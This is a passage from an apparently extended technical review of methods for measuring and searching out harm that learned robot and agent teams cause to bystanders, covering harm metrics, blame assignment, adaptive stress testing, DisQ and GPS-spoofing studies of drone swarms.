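The absolute value makes improvements count as much as losses. *Be Considerate* points out that both measures concern the agent's own future abilities. The robots in the corridor can reverse out at any time, so they lose few options, and the worker's lost time isn't counted.

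Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot to estimate another agent's interests by imagining that the two had swapped places. In a gridworld where the robot and a cat could injure each other, robots that gave more weight to the cat's estimated value harmed it less often. The method assumes that the same things are bad for both agents, which is plausible for collisions. But a robot unaffected by noise or smoke would be poor at estimating how much they harm others.

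*Be Considerate* uses the other parties' own value functions instead. If r₁ is the acting agent's reward, the version for an agent that finishes before others begin adds one term at the final state s′:

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V)V(s′).

Each V is a possible value function for someone who will use the environment afterwards, P(V) is its probability, and γ is the discount factor. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent weighs its own reward against everyone else's. Another version handles agents that act at the same time by adding the others' rewards at every step.

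In an experiment with this second version, two agents in a gridworld need the only key to a factory. One learns its policy, and the other follows a fixed, hand-written one.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Learning agent's reward | Other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

The learning agent leaves with the key when it puts almost no weight on the other agent. Returning the key lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other agent's by 90, so its behaviour changes at a weight of 1/90. Above a weight of 1, it lets the other agent go first, giving up 8 points so that the other gains 8. A tester who looked only at the learning agent's score would see −24 as the best result, although it is by far the worst for the pair.

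A tester can calculate the other parties' value without using it in training. Leaving it out of training may make the test more informative, because a team trained to do well on one measure of harm may still cause harm that the measure misses.

Some oracles also give credit for helping people, which can hide harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) counts only losses relative to a default action:

E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))],

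where U is a person's utility. If a fleet delays a worker by ten minutes on one day and saves ten minutes on another, the average change is zero but the average harm is five minutes a day. *Be Considerate* has a related variant that gives no credit for improving on the initial state, though the paper acknowledges that an agent might still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it out.

The main weakness of all these measures is that someone must supply the value functions. *Be Considerate* leaves open how to obtain realistic value functions and how to compare people whose rewards have different scales. If a tester assumes that the worker values only time, the measure will count a delay during a fire the same as an equal delay on an ordinary shift.

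### Measuring lost control instead of lost value

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* avoids the need to know a bystander's goals by measuring their influence on what happens next. The bystander's *empowerment* is the mutual information between their next H actions and the state H steps later:

E(s) = I(A₀, …, A_H₋₁; S_H | S₀ = s).

Empowerment is zero when the bystander's actions make no difference. The paper adds up empowerment along each run, with later steps counting for less, and subtracts the total under the learned assistant from the total under a reference assistant. A positive result means the bystander has lost influence. This measure can detect a loss that reachability misses. If robots open and close a door on their own schedule, the room behind it stays reachable, but whether a worker gets in no longer depends on what the worker does.

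The researchers tested learned assistants in 400 random layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, with H = 3. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96% when these assistants were trained to infer and serve the user's goal, and 27% when they were trained to increase the user's empowerment. Any loss above zero counts under the paper's definition, so these rates do not measure how severe the losses were.

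The reference assistant acted at random, which affects the results. In some layouts the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the learned assistant did not move it. A random assistant may move the box by accident, so the learned one scores as harmful, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant. The experiments also had only one assistant, so they do not show how the measure works for a team.

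### RECON: dividing a joint penalty among robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian developed RECON to reduce side effects that several robots cause together. It starts from a harm cost for the whole team and divides it among the robots in four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best policy for its own task, ignoring side effects. This is the *naive policy*.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty that these policies produce together.
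3. If the penalty is above a tolerance limit, the method gives each robot a share of the blame.
4. Each robot plans again, treating its share as a penalty to avoid.

The last step prioritizes the task over avoiding side effects. At each state, the robot keeps only the actions whose long-term task value is close enough to the best available, then picks the one with the lowest penalty. If the designer allows no loss on the task, the robot can avoid a side effect only when an equally good route exists. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this priority is unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

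The joint penalty in state s is

R(s) = Σ_d Σ_k βₖ ln(α_d Nₖ + 1).

Here d is a feature that robots can change, such as the size of the shelf being carried, and k is one of its values, such as "large". Nₖ is the number of robots with that value, βₖ sets the scale of the penalty, and α_d sets how sensitive the penalty is to the number of robots. The penalty uses a logarithm so that each additional robot adds less to it, because eleven robots block a corridor hardly more than ten do.

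To assign blame, RECON considers a robot's *counterfactual neighbours*. These are reachable states that differ from the current one only in harm-related features that the robot controls. A robot with a large shelf might have a small one instead, with everything else unchanged. The blame for robot i is

bᵢ = ½[R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)],

Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ,

where R* is the highest possible joint penalty, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the minimum is over the robot's neighbours s′. The first line measures how much the robot could have reduced the penalty by itself. The second scales the results so that the shares add up to the joint penalty.

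If two of three robots are carrying large shelves, with a scale of 10 and a sensitivity of 1, the joint penalty is 10 ln 3 = 10.99. Either carrier could have reduced it to 10 ln 2 = 6.93 by not carrying a large shelf. The third robot's only neighbouring state is one in which it also carries a large shelf, which would raise the penalty to its maximum of 10 ln 4 = 13.86.

| Robot | Lowest penalty among its neighbours | b | Share of blame |
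|---|---|---|---|
| First carrier | 6.93 | 8.96 | 4.20 |
| Second carrier | 6.93 | 8.96 | 4.20 |
| Robot without a large shelf | 13.86 | 5.49 | 2.58 |

The third robot did nothing to block the corridor and could only have made things worse, but it still gets some of the blame because the R* term gives every robot 6.93 to begin with. Without that term, the differences would be 4.05 for each carrier and −2.88 for the third robot. Rustagi and Saisubramanian add the term to prevent shares that are negative or larger than the joint penalty, but it also gives the third robot almost a quarter of the blame. If a robot's current state also counts as one of its neighbours, the shares become 3.96, 3.96 and 3.06, which raises the third robot's share further.

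The shares can still guide planning, since the carriers have the strongest reason to change. But the third robot may take a detour that helps nobody, and an investigator shouldn't treat its share of 2.58 as a measure of its responsibility for the blockage.

The penalty formula also conflicts with RECON's assumption that robots do no or negligible harm when they act alone. A lone robot carrying a large shelf gets a penalty of 10 ln 2 = 6.93, which would trigger blame under the researchers' tolerance of zero. A second shelf adds only 4.05, even though it closes the corridor. One remedy is to use 10 ln N for one or more carriers, which gives 0 for one, 6.93 for two and 10.99 for three.

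Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings, where robots collected samples near coral, cooked in a shared kitchen or moved warehouse shelves. For teams of 25 robots, they changed the policies of 10% to 100% of the robots, starting with those that had the most blame. RECON reduced the penalty substantially without changing most robots' policies. In certain cases, some side effects remained even when every robot replanned, because no equally good way of doing the task avoided them.

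The researchers then changed half the robots' policies and varied the size of the team. RECON and its variants produced lower penalties than the other methods. With 100 robots, the basic version of RECON took an average of 4 minutes to find a solution in the coral setting, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen. The penalties were calculated with the same function that RECON used to assign blame, so the comparisons show that RECON reduces the harms this function penalizes, but not that it reduces harm in general.

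In the trial with two real wheeled robots, the share of side-effect states fell from 40.33% under the naive policy to 10.33% with a version of RECON that uses supervised learning to estimate penalties for situations the original policies did not produce. No policy could avoid side effects entirely on this map. An adapted form of the *Be Considerate* reward did worse than the naive policy, at 46.83%. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the joint penalty being smaller when there are few robots, which makes each robot less cautious. The trial used a single map with harmful places marked in advance, and its policies were planned, not learned, so although the results are encouraging for RECON, they are weak evidence about large learned teams.

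### Harms that nobody listed

A designer can't list every harm in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but drives quickly through puddles and soaks people on the pavement. A named-event oracle without an entry for splashing would pass every run. RECON would also miss the splashing, because its monitor needs the penalty function in advance. General measures such as empowerment need no list of harms, but they can only use what the simulator represents, so they would miss the splashing too if the simulator didn't include water.

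People who share the space with the agents can help identify harms that other measures miss. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that learns about side effects by asking people for feedback. The robot focuses on the states where an answer would teach it most, and chooses between detailed questions and ones that take less effort to answer. Testers could similarly show recordings to warehouse workers or allied crews and ask what bothers them, without suggesting an answer. Saisubramanian and colleagues caution that feedback can be expensive, biased or late. It also leaves out people nobody thinks to ask, such as residents under a flight path.

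When someone reports a new harm, testers may not need to repeat every run. An oracle needs only the trajectory, so they can apply a new criterion to saved records if those records include the relevant quantity. This is a good reason to record noise, radio traffic and waiting times even if no current oracle uses them.

### Averages hide who bears the harm

Suppose one team makes a single worker wait 60 minutes, and another makes ten workers wait 6 minutes each. The total is the same, but the single worker may have missed a medical appointment. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that adding up each person's expected harm can also give inappropriate answers. Making one person lose 100 minutes for certain has the same expected total as giving each of 1,000 people a 10% chance of losing one minute, but few would consider them equally bad.

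One way to detect an uneven distribution is Jain's fairness index. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, use it as a test oracle for learned teams:

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (N Σ xᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. The index is 1 when all the agents receive the same and 1/N when one receives everything, and a run fails if the index is at or below a chosen threshold. Wang and Xie found that a team with a high total reward can still fail. Their test covers only members of the team, but a tester could put outsiders' losses in place of the rewards. The ten workers who each wait 6 minutes would then score 1, and the group in which one person waits 60 minutes would score 0.1.

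The index can miss serious harm when used this way, because ten workers who all wait 60 minutes also score 1. Testers therefore need to measure the size of the losses as well as their distribution, and set a separate limit for each party, as in the last row of the table of oracles. *Be Considerate* gives an example in which the choice of summary changes what an agent does. The agent has to leave a doll where others can play with it. If the agent maximises the average value to the others, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it moves the doll to shorten the longest journey. If it must avoid making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it is, because any move would take the doll further from one of the players.

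## How can simulation find harmful behaviour that is rare?

An oracle can only detect harm that occurs in the runs it checks. The simplest way to choose those runs is random sampling, in which the tester draws starting positions, order times and other conditions from their expected distributions. If two robots block the corridor in one shift out of 10,000, the tester needs to simulate 10,000 shifts on average to see it once.

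Well-developed safety systems rarely fail, but a guided search can find failures that random sampling misses. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In one large set of simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about once in 5,700. Lee and colleagues also compared a guided search with random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. The guided search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none.

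One advantage of random sampling is that the share of failing runs estimates how often the failure occurs in the simulator. The failure rate in a guided search can't be used this way because the search picks difficult cases on purpose.

Spreading tests evenly wastes fewer runs than choosing them at random. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that places each new test in the emptiest part of the range. Suppose a worker's arrival time runs from 0 to 1 and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that is at 0.5. When there are several conditions, the method fills them in one at a time. The tester can also favour values that make the task harder, such as agents that start close together. On four benchmarks, this approach reduced testing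 effort by more than half compared with random sampling. The even spread still matters because an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one.

### Genetic search

A genetic search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. In the version that Gross and colleagues used to test learned teams, each test case is a list of numbers, or *genes*, that give the starting positions. The search has five steps:

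1. Draw 200 test cases at random.
2. Run the team from each one and calculate its *fitness*, which is better when the team's reward is lower.
3. Keep the two fittest test cases as parents.
4. Create 200 new test cases by taking each gene from one parent or the other, then shift each gene slightly with a probability of 10%.
5. Replace the old test cases with the new ones and repeat.

A budget of 1,000 runs therefore allows five rounds.

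The corridor shows why combining two test cases can help. Suppose the genes are the times when the two robots enter and the worker arrives. Each robot takes ten seconds to pass through, and the robots travel side by side when both are inside. The tester defines fitness as the free width of the corridor when the worker arrives, and a narrower width is better.

| Test case | Robots enter at | Worker arrives at | Free width on arrival |
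|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 10 s and 22 s | 28 s | 1.8 m |
| Second parent | 25 s and 27 s | 36 s | 1.8 m |
| Child with the second parent's robots and the first parent's worker | 25 s and 27 s | 28 s | 0.6 m |

Neither parent blocks the worker, but both leave less room than an empty corridor, so the search keeps them and combines them into a child that is a failure. If fitness were the team's reward, all three would score the same two points and the search would have no basis for choosing these parents. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in a pole-balancing task, where every successful run earns the same reward. A search for harm to outsiders needs a fitness measure that changes as the team gets closer to causing that harm.

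The genes must also affect the outcome. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, the genes set only the starting positions, and the simulator redrew everything else on every run. Those positions explained 7.0% of the variation in reward in one environment and 0.4% in another. When the genes have so little influence, a test case may score as very fit only because the team had bad luck on that run, and its offspring will then be no worse for the team than random test cases. Adding the other starting conditions to the genes would give the search more control over the outcome.

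### Adaptive stress testing

This kind of genetic search chooses how a run begins and leaves the rest to chance. *Adaptive stress testing* also chooses what happens during the run. Lee and colleagues train a second agent, the adversary, to pick a disturbance xₜ at every step, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. Its goal is the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a set E of failures:

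maximise Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to s_end ∈ E,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the disturbance in state sₜ. The probability matters because almost any system fails if its surroundings behave badly enough. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment.

The adversary's reward has three parts:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end;
- a bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing.

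Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose the corridor is blocked if one robot pauses (probability 0.1) and a worker arrives in the same few seconds (0.05). The natural logarithms add up to −2.30 − 3.00 = −5.30. If a motor fault with a probability of 0.0001 would also block the corridor, the fault scores −9.21, so the adversary learns to choose the pause and arrival instead.

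The adversary can treat the simulator as a black box. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program with hidden internal state. They let the adversary choose the simulator's random seed at each step. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to a promising moment by replaying them, then try a different seed from there. After each step, the simulator outputs only the probability of what happened, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one. A tester could use the same method on a learned team without access to its networks.

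The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Some of the three-aircraft cases were failures of coordination. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. In rare arrangements, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and ended up with the same instruction, so they converged without separating in height. Tests with two aircraft could not have produced this failure. The developers already knew about the problem, which suggests that the search finds real faults. ACAS X is not a team trained by trial and error, so the result shows what the method can find but doesn't indicate how often learned teams fail.

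Lee and colleagues also describe a version that compares two systems. It runs two simulators from the same seeds and rewards the adversary when the system under test fails but the baseline does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. In 27,000 runs for each comparison, the search found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. To test for harm to outsiders, the second simulator could contain the same warehouse without the robots, so that the search would look for harm that the team adds.

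The method's reward treats all failures alike, so a likely short delay ranks above an unlikely injury unless the tester searches for each separately. The most likely failure is also a poor measure of total risk, because thousands of less likely failures may together be more probable. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) adds that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. A failure may still exist even if the method finds none.

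### The crosswalk study

The method moved from aircraft to cars in a study by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians cross. The car follows a hand-written driving model, not a learned policy. At every step, the search controls each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. Its reward is

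- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out first;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how far the chosen accelerations and errors are from their expected values.

The large penalty makes the search find a collision first and then look for more likely ones. The distance term helps before any run has produced a collision, because it scores near misses higher.

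The search exploited a flaw in the driving model, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. In one of the three scenarios, a pedestrian kept walking almost normally and stepped off the kerb, leaving the car too little time to stop. Koren and colleagues blamed the car for this collision and suggested that it should also watch the area beyond the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian in the other two scenarios, where the pedestrian moved towards the car.

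They also compared two ways of training the adversary, a neural network and a tree search. In two of the three scenarios, the neural network needed less than 0.2% as many simulator steps as the tree search. In the third, where an almost normal walk was enough to cause a collision, it needed about 43% as many.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 test learned policies more simply. They choose only the starting conditions, but use information from the policy or its training to decide which starts are worth running.

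### DisQ: disagreement between agents

Gross and colleagues' DisQ is designed for learned teams whose agents are trained by Q-learning. In Q-learning, a network predicts the total future reward, or *Q-value*, of each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Since all the agents share one reward, their highest Q-values should be similar, and a large difference suggests that at least one agent's prediction is wrong.

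If Qᵢ is agent i's highest prediction in state s, the disagreement is the sum of the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Qᵢ − Qⱼ| over all pairs i < j.

Two agents that expect rewards of 100 and 20 have a disagreement of 80. A third that expects 90 raises the total to 80 + 10 + 70 = 160. A state s has a *Q-value gap* if its total disagreement, D(s), is greater than a threshold λ. To set λ, the tester runs 25 random episodes and takes the value that 90% of their starting disagreements fall below. DisQ then checks each proposed start and runs only those with a gap. The check takes one calculation per agent and no simulation. In a genetic search, starts without a gap get the worst possible fitness.

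Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents each have to cover a different landmark. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows the destination but cannot move, so it has to direct another. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. Each method could use 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 25 times.

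A run counted as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing. The failure rate for random testing is therefore about 5%, or slightly higher where many runs tie at the threshold.

| Environment and training | Random | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, decentralised, 32,000 steps | 5.0% | 9.5% | 21.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, decentralised, 128,000 steps | 5.0% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
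| Simple Spread, 3 agents, centralised | 5.0% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Speaker Listener, decentralised | 5.0% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Coin Collector, decentralised | 5.6% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The result at 32,000 steps is among DisQ's best. Its advantage over plain genetic search disappeared with four times as much training. With three centrally trained agents, plain genetic search did much better. DisQ also did worse than plain genetic search on agents with very little training, whose predictions were still poor.

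The rates also leave out the number of runs. At 32,000 steps, genetic search with DisQ found 897 failures in 4,125 runs, while plain genetic search found 2,373 in 24,987. DisQ makes more sense when each run takes a lot of computation, as in a detailed warehouse simulation. The plain search finds more failures when each run takes little.

DisQ had no useful effect in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the starting positions barely affect the outcome because the wizard has little to do until the knight is hurt. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random episodes of this environment and of two-agent Simple Spread, under both kinds of training, to find out when gaps appear.

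| Failing runs | Gap at the start | Gap only later | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, decentralised | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
| Simple Spread, centralised | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, decentralised | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, centralised | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |

About 10% of all starts have a gap because of how the threshold is set, so 22.3% is only about twice the rate expected by chance. In decentralised Simple Spread, most failures developed a gap after the run began, when DisQ no longer checks for one. Checking at every step would catch more of these failures but would require running the simulation, which DisQ is meant to avoid. It would also produce false alarms, because 37.6% of the successful runs had a gap at some point.

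Checking for gaps between the agents' predictions at every step would not help with the centrally trained teams, where gaps were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones. These agents share one network, so their predictions differ only when their observations differ. If the network predicts badly in some situation, all the agents can be wrong and still agree.

DisQ does not work directly on policies trained with PPO, because those policies output action probabilities instead of reward predictions. In many other methods, the agents share a single value estimate, so there is no disagreement to measure.

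### Searching for harm instead of low reward

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion does not count harm that the reward fails to penalise. Most harm to bystanders falls into this category. Their data show that a reward threshold can also miss harm that the reward does penalise, such as collisions between team members. In decentralised Simple Spread with two agents, the agents collided in 47.6% of failing runs and 21.7% of passing ones. Since only about 5% of runs fail, roughly nine out of ten runs with a collision passed.

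An explicit harm oracle in place of the reward threshold would classify the completed runs correctly, but in a genetic search with DisQ, the reward also affects which runs take place. A search for harm to outsiders would need to replace it in three places:

| Part of the search | With reward R | With harm h compared with a baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | R(τ) < θ | h(τ) − h(τ₀) > d |
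| Fitness | −R(τ) | h(τ) − h(τ₀), or a measure of how close the run came to harm |
| Which starts to run | Agents disagree about future reward | A separate model predicts harm, or the search runs every start |

The last row matters in the corridor, where both robots correctly expect to deliver their shelves. Their predictions agree, so DisQ would probably skip the start that traps the worker. To measure whether DisQ helps with a particular harm, a tester could run a random sample of the starts it rejects and compare how often the harm occurs in those and in the starts it selects.

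The failure threshold d should also be based on what the affected people can tolerate, such as how long a worker can safely wait. Setting it at the lowest 5% of rewards is useful for comparing search methods, but about 5% of runs then count as failures even if the team is harmless.

Testers can add such an oracle with existing software. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that wraps around a simulator and runs the tester's own code before and after each reset and each step. It works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two widely used interfaces for single-agent and multi-agent simulators. In the corridor example, code that runs before a shift could set the starting positions of the robots and the worker. Code that runs after each step could measure the free width and add to a timer if the worker was waiting in front of a gap under 0.8 m. Code that runs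 at the end of the shift could compare the total wait with the limit and save the full record.

Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, which is a drawback when harm is rare. Its developers have also not studied it with third-party simulators such as the driving simulator Carla. Testers should keep some random runs, as the developers' moon-landing example shows. Two guided searches found particular clusters of failures, while random testing revealed that the lander was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right.

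### Finding different failures

Adaptive stress testing is prone to finding the same problem, such as a blocked corridor, many times. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. They searched for 25 failures, first with the usual reward and then with a bonus for paths that differed from those already found.

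| Type of failure | Usual reward | Bonus for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| A car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| The two cars get too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

With the usual reward, the search kept sending a pedestrian towards a car that had already stopped. The bonus revealed two other types of failure, including one that needs both cars.

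INDAGO-Nexus, presented in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025), uses a genetic search to find varied starting conditions that cause a policy to fail. The researchers first train a small neural network on records of the policy's training to estimate how likely a starting condition is to cause a failure. The search then looks for conditions that are both likely to cause failure and different from those already chosen, and runs only the final selection in the simulator. To count distinct failures, the researchers group the failing runs by how the agent moved.

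INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 distinct failures in a parking task and 5.5 in a driving task, compared with 5 and 3 for an earlier version that considered only the likelihood of failure. It found no more distinct failures than the earlier version in a task with a walking humanoid robot, and it found fewer total failures in the parking task, 10 instead of 14.5. All three tasks had a single learned agent, so the results do not show whether the method can find joint side effects.

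The network that predicts failures could supply the harm estimate that DisQ lacks. Testers would need to label the training records with a harm oracle, which they can do only if those records include the outsiders. If no outsiders were in the corridor during training, the network has no examples of harm to learn from.

MASTest, a method from 2024, uses diversity to test teams of agents. According to Gross and colleagues, it alters the agents' actions to create new tests, then measures how varied the resulting behaviour is, both for individual agents and for the team. It also considers how severe and how frequent the failures are. Unlike DisQ, it has to run each test before assessing it. Gross and colleagues compared DisQ only with random and genetic search, so their experiments do not show whether DisQ or MASTest finds more failures.

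It would be more useful to group failures that harm outsiders by who is harmed, where the harm happens and how many agents it requires. Grouping them by the agents' movements may not be enough, because two robots can follow almost the same paths past an empty doorway as past an occupied one.

### Simulated bystanders

All of these searches depend on how the simulated people behave. In Koren and colleagues' study, pedestrians hold a steady course on average, with small random changes that do not depend on the car. The researchers point out that real pedestrians' movements may depend on where the car is and whether they are paying attention. For example, a person might stop if they see the car but keep walking if they are looking at a phone. Because the search ranks collisions by probability, an error in the pedestrian model changes which ones it reports.

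A model based on data can still leave out something important. Lee and colleagues took their two-aircraft encounters from a model fitted to radar records of US airspace. But their simulated pilots always obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and never received the traffic alerts that ACAS X gives before it tells a pilot to manoeuvre. Real pilots with those alerts would be less likely to turn suddenly towards another aircraft, so the researchers concluded that such failures were even rarer than their model predicted.

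Different simplifications distort the results in different ways. In the corridor, a tester might choose among these models of a worker:

| Simulated worker | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Always steps aside in time | Hides blockages and near misses |
| Walks steadily and never reacts | Produces collisions that an attentive person would avoid |
| Moves in any physically possible way | Produces collisions that no robot could avoid |
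| Repeats a recorded walk | Looks realistic, but walks on as if the robots were not there |

No single model suits every purpose, so it makes sense to repeat a search with several. A blockage that occurs with all of them is probably caused by a fault in the team. If it occurs with only one, the tester should find out whether real workers behave as that model assumes. How people react over many days also matters. In Psarou and colleagues' traffic simulation, the training methods that had seemed least harmful became the worst once human drivers sometimes changed roads.

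A model can also make a plausible event look almost impossible by treating people's actions as independent. Suppose each of ten workers has a 1% chance of heading for the exit in a given minute. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so in the same minute is 1 in 10²⁰, and a search for likely failures would rank it near the bottom. But a fire alarm would make it almost certain. The tester should therefore make the alarm a separate scenario, then search for the most likely harm after it sounds.

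### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A search that controls the bystander can cause a collision by making the person run into a robot that has already stopped. Developers learn little from such a result about how to improve the team. Corso and colleagues tried to exclude these cases with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that define safe distances and how a vehicle must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. In a test with one pedestrian, the original search mostly found collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the rules added, the car behaved improperly in every collision found, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

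Filtering failures by fault is risky when robots cause side effects jointly. In the corridor, two robots could each keep a safe distance and obey the speed limit, yet together block the worker. A filter that checks the robots one at a time will find neither at fault and discard the failure.

Another approach is to check whether any policy could have avoided the harm. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* runs each test with several policies. A test that every policy fails gets a difficulty score of 0 and is discarded. For any other test, the score is the share of policies that fail it, so a test that four out of five policies fail scores 0.8.

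This filter would remove many unavoidable crashes, but it could also remove avoidable ones. If all five policies learned from the same reward, they may all drive two shelves side by side through the corridor, and the filter would treat the blockage as unavoidable. The tester can prevent this by adding a cautious hand-written policy that sends the robots through in single file. This policy leaves 1.8 m free, so it passes the test and shows that the learned teams could have avoided the harm.

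## What do tests with hostile, faulty or unfamiliar participants reveal?

In most of the searches described so far, the team's messages arrive, every member works, and all the members trained together. Any of these conditions can fail in operation, and three kinds of test show what happens when one does.

| Test | What the tester changes | Question | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Sensor readings or messages | Can wrong or missing information lead the team to harm someone? | A robot reports a position one metre from its real one |
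| Fault | One member stops or misbehaves | Do the other members stay safe around it? | A robot stops halfway along with its shelf |
| Unfamiliar partner | The team shares its space with systems or people it never trained with | Do the team's habits work with someone whose habits differ? | Another company's robots use the same corridor |

Researchers usually score these tests by the team's success or collisions. To learn about harm to outsiders, a tester has to add them to the scene and record what happens to them.

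### Interference with sensors and messages

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, June 2026) reports how two well-known flocking rules behave when one simulated drone receives false satellite positions. The study used fuzzing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on many altered inputs to find failures. Both rules are hand-written and add up a pull towards the destination, a pull towards neighbouring drones that holds the formation together, and a push away from obstacles and from drones that are too close.

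Neighbours of the drone with the false position crashed because they reacted to where it appeared to be. The drone itself did not crash. The Vicsek algorithm gave holding the formation more weight than avoiding obstacles, so a drone with accurate sensors followed its neighbour into an obstacle. The Olfati-Saber algorithm put avoiding collisions first, but this could leave a drone stuck in front of an obstacle with other drones packed around it, and another drone then flew into it. Two drones could also collide while each was steering round the obstacle.

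The two rules have opposite priorities, and both failed, but their failures endanger different bystanders. A drone that flies into an obstacle could hit a crane with someone in the cab, while two drones that collide mainly endanger people underneath.

Larger swarms were more fragile. With the smaller of two position errors, the search found a failure under the first rule in 28% of missions with five drones and 83% of missions with 15. Under the second rule, those figures were 61% and 97%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to larger swarms being denser. As with any guided search, these percentages are not accident rates. The simulations had no wind and kept the obstacle in one place.

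A learned team may not have the specific flaws of these two rules, but it can have the same kind of dependence if its members react to each other's positions. Its designers also balance competing goals by weighting them in the reward. Zhou and colleagues, for example, reward their drones both for avoiding obstacles and for staying together. An engineer can read a hand-written rule to find out which goal takes priority, but with a trained network the only way may be to disturb the team and watch how it responds.

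In the study, missions in which a drone passed close to the obstacle were generally more vulnerable, so testers can use small clearances in ordinary runs to decide where to look first. After a disturbance, they should measure the distance from every drone to every outsider, because the drone with the bad reading may itself fly normally.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a learned team's safety costs can rise while its task reward looks normal, so reward alone is a poor indicator of safety problems. The same is true without interference, as the collisions in Gross and colleagues' passing runs showed.

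Passing one interference test is weak evidence that a team will pass another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on learned teams in 18 tasks, including flying quadrotors, handling objects with robot hands and controlling traffic lights. They applied 13 kinds of disturbance to the agents' observations, their actions or the physical conditions. Teams that coped well with disturbed actions did not reliably cope with disturbed observations, and teams that coped with small disturbances to every agent did not reliably cope with a large disturbance to one. Testers therefore need to test each type of disturbance separately, on single agents and on the whole team.

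The training method affected which disturbances a team could handle. Teams trained with an algorithm that adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with two versions of PPO coped better with disturbed observations. Sharing one network among the agents often made teams less robust, though Li, Mao and colleagues still recommend it when the agents are identical. All these results measure reward, so they show how well the team kept working but not whether it stayed safe for others.

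### Lost messages and wrong messages

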